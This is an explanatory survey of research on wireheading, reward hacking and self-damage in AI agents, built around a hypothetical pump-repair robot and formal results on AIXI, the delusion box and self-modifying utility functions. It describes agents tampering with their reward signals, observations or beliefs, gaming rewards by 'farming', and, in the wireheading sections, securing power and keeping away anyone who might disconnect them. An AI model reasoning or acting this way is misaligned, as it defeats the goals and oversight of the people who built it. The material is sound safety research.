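# Wireheading and self-damage in artificial agents: can designers prevent them?

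## What are wireheading and self-damage, and why would an agent do either?

An artificial agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward, or of the device that measures it, instead of doing the work its designers meant the reward to encourage. Self-damage is the wider category of changes an agent makes to itself that destroy it, disable it or turn it towards some other end. Both are possible because the parts of a real machine that do its thinking and measuring are in the same world as everything else it can act on.

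An *agent*, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes and what its designers set it to achieve. In the standard model, the agent takes an action at each step, and its surroundings return an observation and a number called the *reward signal*, usually between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement learning* means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The designers choose the rule that produces the number. They might give a chess program 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the program then has only those numbers to guide it.

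Some agents instead use a *utility function*, a rule that scores possible futures, and rank their options by the scores of the futures they expect. A reward has to reach the agent through some channel, such as a wire or a memory cell, while a utility function applies to futures that have not happened yet. *Self-modification* is any change an agent makes to its own code, memory, goals or hardware, from harmlessly speeding up a search routine to removing a processor.

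### A robot that can open its own casing

Suppose a robot repairs pumps in a workshop. When it finishes a pump, a test bench runs it, and if the pump works, the bench sends a reward pulse down a wire into the robot's body. The robot carries screwdrivers, cutters and a soldering iron, which could open its own casing as easily as a pump's housing, and its arm can reach the wire. The designers want working pumps, but three different things can go wrong.

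The robot may open its casing and put a steady voltage on the wire, so that it receives full reward at every step while the broken pumps pile up. This is wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes it with two functions. The designer's utility function $u$ gives the state of the workshop $s$ its proper score, $u(s)$, but the robot receives $d(u(s))$, where $d$ represents any change to the score before it reaches the robot. In an intact robot, $d$ leaves the score unchanged. After the tampering, $d$ returns 1 for every input, so the reward no longer carries any information about the pumps.

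Or the robot may damage itself by experimenting. While working on pumps, it has learned that disconnecting an unfamiliar cable and watching what stops is a quick way to find out what the cable does. It then tries this on a cable inside its own casing that carries power to its processor. This is a *fatal experiment*, an action that an agent takes to learn the result, but that destroys or disables the agent before it can use what it learned.

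In the last case, the robot rewrites its planning software to run faster, but the new version has a slightly different test for when a repair counts as finished, or has lost the routine for an older type of pump. Nothing crashes, so the change looks like a success at first. The robot's *successor*, the changed machine that acts from then on, judges its work by the altered test and so finds nothing to correct. In *The Wirehead Problem*, a talk on machine intelligence, Tyler expects such damage to be hard to avoid, because an agent must understand its own goals well before it can recognise which changes would wreck them.

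### Why the causes differ

The robot cut its power cable because it did not know what the cable did. With an accurate model of its own wiring, it would have had no reason to make the cut, since it would have learned nothing and given up every later repair. Wireheading, by contrast, can result from accurate knowledge. A robot with a perfect wiring diagram can predict exactly what a voltage on the reward wire will do, and if its only aim is a large number, it has a reason to apply that voltage itself. In *AIXIjs*, a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, Aslanides (2017) writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the rational thing to do for an agent that maximises reward.

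Africa and Ting (2025) make this reasoning exact with a short proof in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* The proof assumes that reward runs from 0 to 1 at each step, that honest work yields at most $r$ on average, with $r$ below 1, and that touching the wire always yields 1. It also assumes that the agent discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction $\gamma$ of the same reward now. Touching the wire for ever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, while one step of honest work followed by the best possible behaviour is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Touching the wire for ever is therefore worth at least $1-r$ more, whatever the value of $\gamma$. If the repair robot gets 0.2 per step from honest work and $\gamma$ is 0.9, touching the wire for ever is worth 10, and one honest step followed by the wire is worth 9.2.

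The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. The wire must be within reach in every situation, and it must deliver full reward forever. A sealed casing breaks the first condition, and a battery that runs flat while the robot sits holding the wire breaks the second. The proof also assumes that the agent cares only about the number it receives, which some theorists dispute for more sophisticated agents. Tomasik (2014) suggests two reasons why an agent might leave its reward alone: it may be too limited to find out how to fake it, or capable enough to foresee that faking it would serve its present goals badly. He calls the argument speculative and expects experience with real systems to test it.

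Better self-knowledge would have saved the robot from the power cable, but it does not protect against wireheading and may lead to it. The faulty rewrite of the planning software is harder to classify, because the robot may know every line of code it is changing and still misjudge what it will pursue after the change.

Wireheading can also lead to self-damage. A robot that feeds itself reward and ignores its battery will stop working, just as if it had cut its own power cable. But a wireheading agent can also stay active. Tyler compares such agents to heroin addicts, who have short-circuited their pleasure but still need money to maintain their supply, and sometimes commit crimes to get it. A wireheading robot similarly has reason to secure electricity and keep away anyone who might disconnect it.

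### Where the word comes from

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. Readers usually trace it to Larry Niven, whose novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) is about a man who apparently starved to death while a current stimulated the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven drew on experiments from the 1950s, in which James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats with electrodes in their brains would stimulate themselves compulsively. It is less certain who first used the word. One contributor to a web forum thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, remembers it from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), though another asks whether Burroughs meant the same thing by it. AI researchers adopted both the word and the image of a creature with direct access to the signal that was supposed to guide it.

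### Wireheading and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and most of it involves no tampering. In one well-known case, a program learning to play a boat-racing game found that it could circle one spot and collect a stray reward repeatedly without reaching the finishing line. The score counter worked correctly, but the designers had chosen a score that did not track what they wanted. The repair robot could do the same by breaking sound pumps and then mending them, since each mended pump would pass the test bench and earn a legitimate reward pulse. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) calls this "farming" and distinguishes it from wireheading, where the agent acts on its own reward channel. His example of farming is an agent that drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up is rewarded.

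Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) instead treat wireheading as separate from "specification gaming", their term for what the boat-racing program did. They conjecture that these two make up the whole of misalignment, the mismatch between an agent's goals and its designers'. The disagreement is mostly about labels, and the two faults need different fixes under either scheme. Better rules for what counts as a repair would stop the robot from breaking pumps, but would not stop it from tampering with its reward signal. To prevent that, the designers need a robot that either cannot control its reward signal or does not want to.

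Some cases are hard to classify. Tyler imagines a machine that is meant to cool the planet and whose score comes from a set of thermometers, which it plunges into liquid nitrogen. One can blame the designers for asking for low readings when they wanted a cool planet, or say that the machine corrupted its measuring instruments. His other example is much clearer. A program whose score is a counter of the prime numbers it has found raises the counter without testing any numbers.

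Majha and colleagues add a list of the places where tampering can happen. They begin with a *dualistic agent*, whose model of the world treats its own thinking as outside that world. Their example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. An *embedded agent*, such as any real robot, is a physical part of the world it acts on. Majha and colleagues move from the dualistic agent towards the embedded one by placing the agent's parts in the world one at a time, asking each time whether the agent would gain by altering the newly exposed part. The table applies their six places to the repair robot.

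| Part within reach | What the repair robot would do | When tampering pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Puts a voltage on the wire | Whatever the reward depends on |
| Reward function | Rewrites the rule so that every state of the workshop earns full reward | Whatever the reward depends on |
| Observation | Feeds its camera a picture of a running pump | When the reward depends on observations |
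| Observation function | Alters its vision software so that every scene shows a running pump | When the reward depends on observations |
| Belief | Edits its memory to hold "all pumps repaired" | When the reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update | Replaces the routine that forms its beliefs, so that anything it sees counts as proof of a repair | When the reward depends on beliefs |

The right-hand column follows from the rule that tampering with a part benefits an agent only if that part feeds into its reward. If the test bench rewards the robot based on the real state of the pumps, the robot gains nothing from a false picture on the camera. If the robot computes its own reward from what the camera shows, it gets the same reward for a false picture as for a finished repair.

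The rule also explains why basing reward on an agent's beliefs is not enough. A cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can gain by closing its eyes. If its reward depended instead on what it believes about the room, closing its eyes would gain it nothing, because it would have no grounds for believing the dirt had gone. But the belief is stored in memory too, and a robot that can edit its memory can write in whichever belief earns the most reward. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether even a mathematically perfect rule for updating beliefs would remove this incentive.

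Majha and colleagues tested four of the six kinds of tampering in software built by Aslanides, where a simulated agent moves around a small grid looking for a tile that dispenses reward. The software originally had a blue tile that alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number the programming language handles safely, roughly 10 to the power of 16. Majha and colleagues added blue tiles that rewrite the reward function, the observations or the observation function. They discussed tampering with beliefs only in theory. Agents that could plan only a few steps ahead sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper, while agents with a long enough planning horizon took it consistently. This is modest evidence, because the agent knew the layout of the grid from the start, apart from the dispenser's position. The runs mainly confirm that a planner built to seek the largest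 reward will go to the tile that produces it.

Majha and colleagues use this list to build a definition. It compares the ways an agent would behave if its actions could affect only the outside world with the ways it behaves when they can also affect its own reward, observations or beliefs. The agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if the two sets of behaviour differ in every environment that allows both. It is *strongly* wirehead-vulnerable if the sets have nothing in common, so that the agent always wireheads. The test is convenient because it depends only on what the agent does, not on its motives, but it also catches innocent changes. A repair robot that recalibrates its own camera and then mends pumps better would count as vulnerable, and Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may include some desirable cases like this.

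The scheme also leaves out much self-damage. All six parts lie on the path that information takes to the reward. The power cable does not, so in these diagrams it belongs to the outside world, like the pumps, and a robot that cuts it has not wireheaded. The scheme omits the faulty rewrite of the planning software because Majha and colleagues are mainly interested in tampering that is the rational choice for the agent, and neither the robot nor anyone else chose that result.

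Welding the casing shut would protect the robot's reward wire, power cable and planning software for now, but the robot's job is opening sealed housings, and it gets better with practice. Tyler thinks that walling off a superintelligent agent's utility function is bound to fail, and that making the agent feel revulsion at changing its goals would only give it a motive to hire someone else to change them. He prefers an agent that does not want its goals changed and defends them itself, but he admits that nobody has proved that real systems would behave that way once they could modify themselves. Can designers block these changes, and would the block still hold once the agent is a better engineer than they are?

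## Would a learning agent run a fatal experiment on itself?

A better learner than the repair robot might have worked out what its power cable did before cutting it. AIXI is the usual test case for whether even the best possible learner could make the same mistake. It has unlimited computing time and forgets nothing, so if it would destroy itself just to find something out, the fault must lie in how it frames the problem. Critics have claimed since the late 2000s that AIXI would do this. Hutter disagrees, and neither side has proved its case.

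### How AIXI chooses an action

At step $t$, AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward. The *history*, written $h$ here, is the record of all earlier actions and percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) build the rest of the definition from these parts in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

AIXI does not know what produces its percepts, so it considers every explanation that a computer program could express. Each explanation is an *environment*, $\nu$, which takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability to each percept that might follow. An environment starts with the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start well ahead of complicated ones. After each percept, AIXI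 multiplies an environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to that percept, then rescales all the weights. Its overall prediction is the weighted average, or *mixture*:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\, \nu(e_t \mid h a_t)$$

Suppose two programs fit everything the robot has seen so far. One treats an unfamiliar cable as a spare and takes 100 bits to write down. The other treats it as a power line and takes 103 bits. The spare-cable program has eight times the weight of the other. Then the robot brushes against the cable and a lamp dims. If the power-line program predicted the dimming with certainty and the spare-cable program gave it a probability of 1/16, the power-line program now has twice the weight of the spare-cable program.

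AIXI uses these predictions to score *policies*. A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule that gives an action for every possible history, and its value is the reward AIXI expects from following it:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k\Big]$$

Here $r_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are the reward and the discount at step $k$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discounts from step $t$ onward. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ puts the value on the same scale as a single reward, so a policy that earns 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value.

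No computer can run AIXI, because the mixture covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can compute $K$. Hutter also defined a reduced version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length $l$ that answer within time $t$. It needs roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ operations per action, which is more than $10^{300}$ even for programs of 1,000 bits. The dispute is therefore about what AIXI's definition implies, and whether the same would be true of real machines with a similar design.

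Critics object to the value formula's assumption that $\pi$ will choose the action at every future step, while the environments in the mixture determine only the percepts. A program in the mixture can predict that an anvil will fall on a metal box, followed by smoke and a dark camera, but not that nothing will compute $\pi$ any more, because the program does not compute $\pi$ itself. No program in the mixture can contain an exact copy of AIXI either, since AIXI is not computable.

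AIXI is a dualistic agent because it treats its own computation as separate from its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think the game is running their brain. An embedded agent is more like a character inside the game, whose thinking is part of what the game computes.

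### The anvil

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that AIXI would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Some of the programs in its mixture predict a large reward for doing so, and AIXI would test them by trying it. It would not predict any special risk, because nothing in its model of the world can change its own computation. He made the same claim about AIXItl.

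Rob Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that showing AIXI its own hardware would not solve the problem. The piece is a mock dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI. Xia proposes a scanner that reads the machine's transistors and feeds AIXI a 0 or a 1 for the state of each. With this and a camera, AIXI could learn in detail how its circuits correspond to its behaviour. Bensinger replies that AIXI would become very good at predicting the scanner's output, but would treat the transistors only as something it observes. It would still score every plan on the assumption that its future actions follow from its present memories, whatever happens to the circuits that store them.

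AIXI's expectations about what would happen after the anvil landed depend on its experience. Bensinger suggests that if it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect to see more clearly once the camera was gone. It might even expect to lift heavier objects without its clumsy body. People can predict better, even if they have never had a brain injury, because they have seen what happens to others and take themselves to be the same kind of thing. AIXI can model a human brain as well as it models anything else, but it cannot infer from seeing a brain stop working when crushed that its own choices would stop too. Two identical AIXIs that met could not learn this from each other either.

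One of Xia's repairs is to punish AIXI as it approaches danger, which works like pain. Her others try to change what AIXI believes. She would delete every program in which good rewards continue after a sign of imminent death. But someone would have to specify in advance every sequence of camera images that could come just before death, and AIXI's definition provides no way to do that. She would also start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it would expect to return there if its body broke. Bensinger thinks this false belief would distort AIXI's other predictions, unless AIXI tested it and found it false.

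His case is stronger on what AIXI cannot represent than on what AIXI would do as a result. A video-game player who is sure that nothing on the screen can hurt him still keeps his character away from lava, because falling in would lower his score. AIXI also tries to maximize its score, so his argument must explain why AIXI would expect the anvil not to lower it.

### Can AIXI expect to die?

An AIXI specialist who replied anonymously to Bensinger's earlier arguments argued that AIXI could avoid the anvil without understanding its own algorithm. For an agent choosing actions, an end to its percepts is equivalent to an endless black screen with the lowest reward. A computer program can easily describe that screen, so AIXI's mixture already includes such futures, and AIXI could avoid the anvil if enough evidence suggested that it led to one.

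Martin and colleagues make a similar point exactly, starting from a technical oddity in the mixture. Some programs fall into an endless calculation and never produce the next percept, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than one. For an environment $\nu$, the shortfall is

$$L_\nu(h a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h a_t)$$

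If the probabilities of the percepts that might follow cutting a cable add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the probability that the agent receives no percept. A policy needs the latest percept to select the next action, so an agent that receives none never acts again, which Martin and colleagues call death. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a permanent state in which every reward is 0.

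Bensinger's criticism that AIXI is implicitly certain it cannot die applies to an older version of the value function, which assumed that percepts never stop, but not to the version Martin and colleagues use.

Their result implies that adding the same constant to every reward can change whether an agent chooses to die. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this doesn't affect behaviour, because every plan gains or loses the same amount. But when death is missing probability, its value stays at 0 however the other rewards change. Suppose the repair robot expects 0.6 per step from working and could end everything by cutting its power cable. Working is worth 0.6 and cutting is worth 0, so it works. If the designers then subtract 1 from every reward, working is worth −0.4 and cutting is still worth 0, so the robot cuts the cable. In general, adding a constant $c$ changes a plan's value by $c$ times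 the discounted share of the future in which the agent is still alive, so a positive constant favours plans that keep the agent alive and a negative one favours plans that end its life sooner.

Martin and colleagues prove that when rewards are never negative, the agent avoids an action that brings certain, immediate death, provided some other action is worth more than 0. They also prove that when all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. The agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way, before it could become a threat. They admit that an agent seeking its own destruction is dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

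These two theorems concern AIμ, a simpler agent than AIXI that knows the true environment from the start and has no need to experiment. AIXI has to estimate the danger, and its estimates are biased because it learns only from the occasions it survives. Suppose one program treats handling live cables as safe, while another gives each attempt a 10% chance of killing the robot. After 20 attempts without harm, the second program's weight relative to the first has fallen to $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of what it was. Any good statistician would update the same way, but only the robot's death would count in favour of the second program, and the robot cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 along the path it takes, however dangerous that path is.

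The bias applies only to actions AIXI has already tried. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An AIXI that never jumps collects no evidence of surviving jumps, so it may continue to treat the cliff as deadly. By the same reasoning, a long run of close calls would make AIXI bolder about the risks it has already taken but need not change its estimate of the anvil's danger, which might still be too low. AIXI can give the anvil a high probability of ending its rewards, but nobody has shown that it will do so before the first experiment.

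The anonymous specialist accepts this and considers it ordinary. AIXI might drop the anvil because it has not yet learned what anvils do, and so might any other learner, including a child.

### Teaching AIXI that its hardware matters

Engineers could give AIXI the missing evidence by tampering with its hardware in small, harmless ways while it watched. Whether it would learn from this depends on a detail of its definition. Cole Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they discovered that they were assuming slightly different versions of AIXI.

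AIXI's definition specifies what it does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen. Tampering can produce such histories. Suppose the robot decides to pick up a screwdriver, but an engineer's electrode on its processor changes the decision to "drop". In the simplest extension of AIXI, the record shows the action "drop", and AIXI plans its next move from there. Wyeth compares this to a clumsy friend taking over your game controller for one move. You learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistake, and AIXI would likewise learn nothing about electrodes.

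Wyeth's variant ignores the recorded actions. At each step, it recomputes from the percepts what AIXI would have chosen at every earlier step. The robot's camera shows its own arm, so the history now shows that the robot chose "pick up" but the arm dropped the screwdriver. The mixture has to account for this, and a simple explanation is that current through that part of the processor changes what the arm does. The agent still cannot represent its choices as something the processor produces. It learns only that interfering with the processor separates its choices from their effects, which may be enough to make it protect the processor.

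Wyeth proves that this works for any computable rule by which outside interference changes the agent's actions. Under such interference, the variant receives each possible sequence of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI that is free from interference but has the rule built into its environment. The variant therefore handles interference as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its environment.

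The step from this theorem to the anvil is informal. Engineers would first have to give the agent data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware without destroying anything. The agent should then favour explanations in which physical damage to its processor corrupts its actions, and see a falling anvil as a serious risk of permanent corruption, perhaps with no further reward. Wyeth expects it to leave the anvil alone. Without the early tampering, the agent has no particular reason to do so, and he acknowledges that the simplest version of AIXI might eventually destroy itself.

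The argument also assumes a physical machine that approximates AIXI very well. A real machine would often choose worse actions than AIXI would, and its choices would improve as it gained computing power. Wyeth points out that such a machine might classify its own past mistakes as corrupted actions and conclude that more computing power prevents corruption, but he has not been able to prove this. He also thinks pain-like rewards would be a sensible extra protection.

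A more direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call *joint AIXI*. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts, while joint AIXI uses a single mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Theorists had usually assumed that this approach would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

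Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn a very easy environment, one that simply returns the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the mixture never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the percepts the agent has actually received shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture does not have this problem. But in the proof an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so it is still unknown whether the agent would behave badly in practice.

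They also prove that if the mixture is rescaled at each step so that its probabilities add up to one, it learns any deterministic, computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Environments that involve chance remain an open problem. Rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so the rescaled agent could represent death only as an endless blank screen.

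Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, a version developed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It extends the mixture to machines that can consult an "oracle" about machines of their own kind, so the agent is no longer too complex to appear in its own hypotheses. The agent still has unlimited computing power, though, and they say it is unclear how it would treat changes that make it smarter. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring go further and describe an agent that is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine computing the universe. That seems to cover every way the world can alter an agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

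None of these results covers the anvil problem, in which an agent might destroy the computer it runs on. Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that AIXI, by definition, cannot represent its own computation as part of the world. Their claim that AIXI would therefore destroy itself is still a conjecture. Hutter is confident that it would not, but that is also a conjecture. According to Wyeth, Hutter's reason is that people long believed in souls separate from their bodies and mostly stayed alive. But unlike AIXI as defined, those people also felt pain.

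### Why thorough explorers come to harm

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a class of learners will destroy themselves by experimenting. The proof does not depend on dualism, and it does not cover AIXI. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other and so can recover from every mistake, but this assumption is false for a robot with a severed power cable.

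Cohen and colleagues study agents that meet a demanding standard called *strong asymptotic optimality*. Such an agent must eventually do as well as the best possible policy could from the agent's current situation, in every computable environment and with probability 1. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if no policy could do better from inside the trap.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", a situation in which some course of action brings close to the maximum reward for ever. A robot that could hold its own reward wire at full voltage indefinitely would violate this assumption. Under these conditions, they prove that any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call the second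 outcome incapacitation because anything that can act freely in the real world can also destroy itself, though they acknowledge that the word would be too strong for a chess program.

The proof relies on the fact that the agent can never rule out a large reward from trying something again. Suppose the robot has tried connecting two particular terminals ten times, with poor results. There is a computable environment that matches everything seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. The robot has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot give up after ten attempts, and the same argument applies after a thousand. The agent therefore tries infinitely often everything it keeps getting the chance to try. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and this falls toward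 zero as the attempts continue.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he thought flight unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

Requiring the agent to do well only on average over time is a weaker standard, but it does not help much. The event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible. The result applies to existing agent designs. Cohen and colleagues discuss three, all of which keep trying everything even when a heaven is available. One, based on Thompson sampling, repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that were the true one. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore whenever they expect to learn enough from it.

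The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, and at some point it may stop. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small agent that reasons in the same way and has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 forever after. The agent assigns a probability of one quarter to the second button working from the start and one half to it never working. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once and returning to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the agent should experiment. But if it presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never work rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops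 experimenting.

In this example, the agent loses only one step's reward if the experiment fails. If a failed press at the start destroyed the agent instead, trying the button would be worth 0.25, the chance that it already works, and the agent would leave it alone. The possible reward is the same in both cases, and the decision changes only because the agent expects to lose more if the press fails. AIXI's decision about the anvil depends on expected loss in the same way. A modest chance of a large reward is enough to make it drop the anvil if it expects to lose only one step's reward on failure, but it needs a far better chance if it expects to lose everything.

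So a dualistic agent can behave prudently if it estimates the danger well, while even an embedded agent that knows exactly how it is built will still come to harm if its designers require it to test every possibility eventually. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's willingness to stop exploring reasonable. However, AIXI may then never discover something valuable.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

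Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called *Mentee* that hands control to a mentor, perhaps a human, whenever it explores. Mentee starts with a set of hypotheses about the environment and another about how the mentor behaves. The more it expects its beliefs to change from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

They prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a substantial amount. If it did, it would keep handing over control and gain infinite information. The second holds because Mentee comes to predict accurately what following the mentor would earn, and would notice if its own behaviour earned less. The mentor need not be an expert, though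 a mediocre one sets a lower standard, which Mentee may exceed.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated ten-by-ten grid with dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step for ever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee averaged more reward over 20 runs than its mentor and all three of the thorough explorers, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The method worked under favourable conditions, since the mentor already knew the one thing that mattered, which was where the traps were.

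A mentor inspecting the repair robot's wiring would need the equivalent knowledge. Cohen and colleagues think it would be even better for the mentor to watch the agent and veto dangerous actions, as long as the mentor can recognise them. In a complicated environment, though, a mentor may avoid a deadly sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and fail to see the danger when the agent proposes it. Mentee only needs its mentor to avoid such actions, whatever the reason. A stricter design by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy lets the agent take an action in a situation only if it has seen the mentor take it there. This requires a world with a limited number of situations that the agent can fully observe.

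Mentee has no such restriction, and Cohen and colleagues claim safety only for its exploration. When it isn't handing control to its mentor, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its mixture, as AIXI does. If the mentor never opened the casing, a robot built this way would have learned nothing from the mentor about the cables inside. It could still cut one while acting on its own, mistakenly believing that it already knew what the cable did.

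## Would an agent that understands itself choose to wirehead?

Suppose the repair robot understands itself well enough to predict what any change to its body or code would do. Whether it would wirehead depends on what it maximises and on whether it judges a change by its current goals or by the goals it would have afterwards.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box* that sits between an agent and the world. The box processes every observation with a program that the agent writes. At the start, it passes everything on unchanged. On the repair robot, the box would fit over the camera and the reward wire, and the robot could set it to produce any picture and any reward.

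Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they maximise and how they weigh the future. Each has explored enough to think that the box probably exists.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises reward, and its reward arrives as part of what it observes. It therefore programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give the agent full reward. The agent will use the box once

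$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

A robot that earns 0.2 per step from honest work needs to be only about 56% sure that the box exists.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a one-time utility of 1 for reaching a goal, such as twenty running pumps, and prefers to reach it early. Its test for success depends only on observations, so it has the box play the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test. The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it sets the box to produce monotonous observations that it can predict correctly every time.

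Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* leaves the box mostly alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it learns nothing from observations generated by a program it wrote itself. But few designers want a machine whose only purpose is to learn, since it would have no particular reason to do useful work such as repairing pumps.

Ring and Orseau argue for most of these claims informally rather than proving them as theorems, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only one that already knows which world it is in. The reasoning for the other three agents is simple enough to be convincing without a formal proof, because each has a utility function that applies to observations, so a false observation scores as well as a true one.

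The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its view intact, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the world. This intact view matters once the agent can die. Ring and Orseau next consider a world that can read and rewrite the agent's program. In the special case they analyse, the world can replace the program only with a "simpleton" that repeats one action and sets its own reward to 0. The best possible reinforcement-learning agent then receives a reward of 1 whenever its original program is running and 0 otherwise. An agent whose sole aim was to keep its program unchanged would get the same scores, so the two would behave identically, and Tyler's comparison of wireheads to addicts who must protect their supply holds exactly in this case.

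*AIXIjs* lets the user watch a reinforcement-learning agent choose to wirehead. The agent plans six steps ahead and at first wanders the grid looking for the reward dispenser. When it comes within six steps of a tile that sets all its rewards to the maximum, it gives up the search and heads straight for the tile. It looked well behaved before then only because the tile was too far away for its plans to include.

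### Which goals should judge the change?

The delusion box changes what an agent observes, but an agent that can edit its own code can instead change how it evaluates its observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, typing one particular string replaces the program's utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens, even if the program loses.

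In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any such change at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real machine could do. It ranks its options by an expected sum of discounted utilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\Big]$$

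Here $t$ is the present step, $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula doesn't specify which utility function $u$ stands for or whose behaviour the agent expects to produce the later history. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how these two things are specified.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions even after it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its modified self would act.

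Suppose the repair robot's current function gives it 0.6 per step for honest work, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The robot can swap this function for one that always returns 1. After the swap, it would have no reason to prefer repairs to idleness, so suppose it stands idle and its old function gives idleness 0. It still completes a repair during the step in which it makes the swap.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Who acts later, in its forecast | Value of keeping its goals | Value of the swap |
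|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or changed agent, with the same result | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present agent | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Changed agent | 6 | 0.6 |

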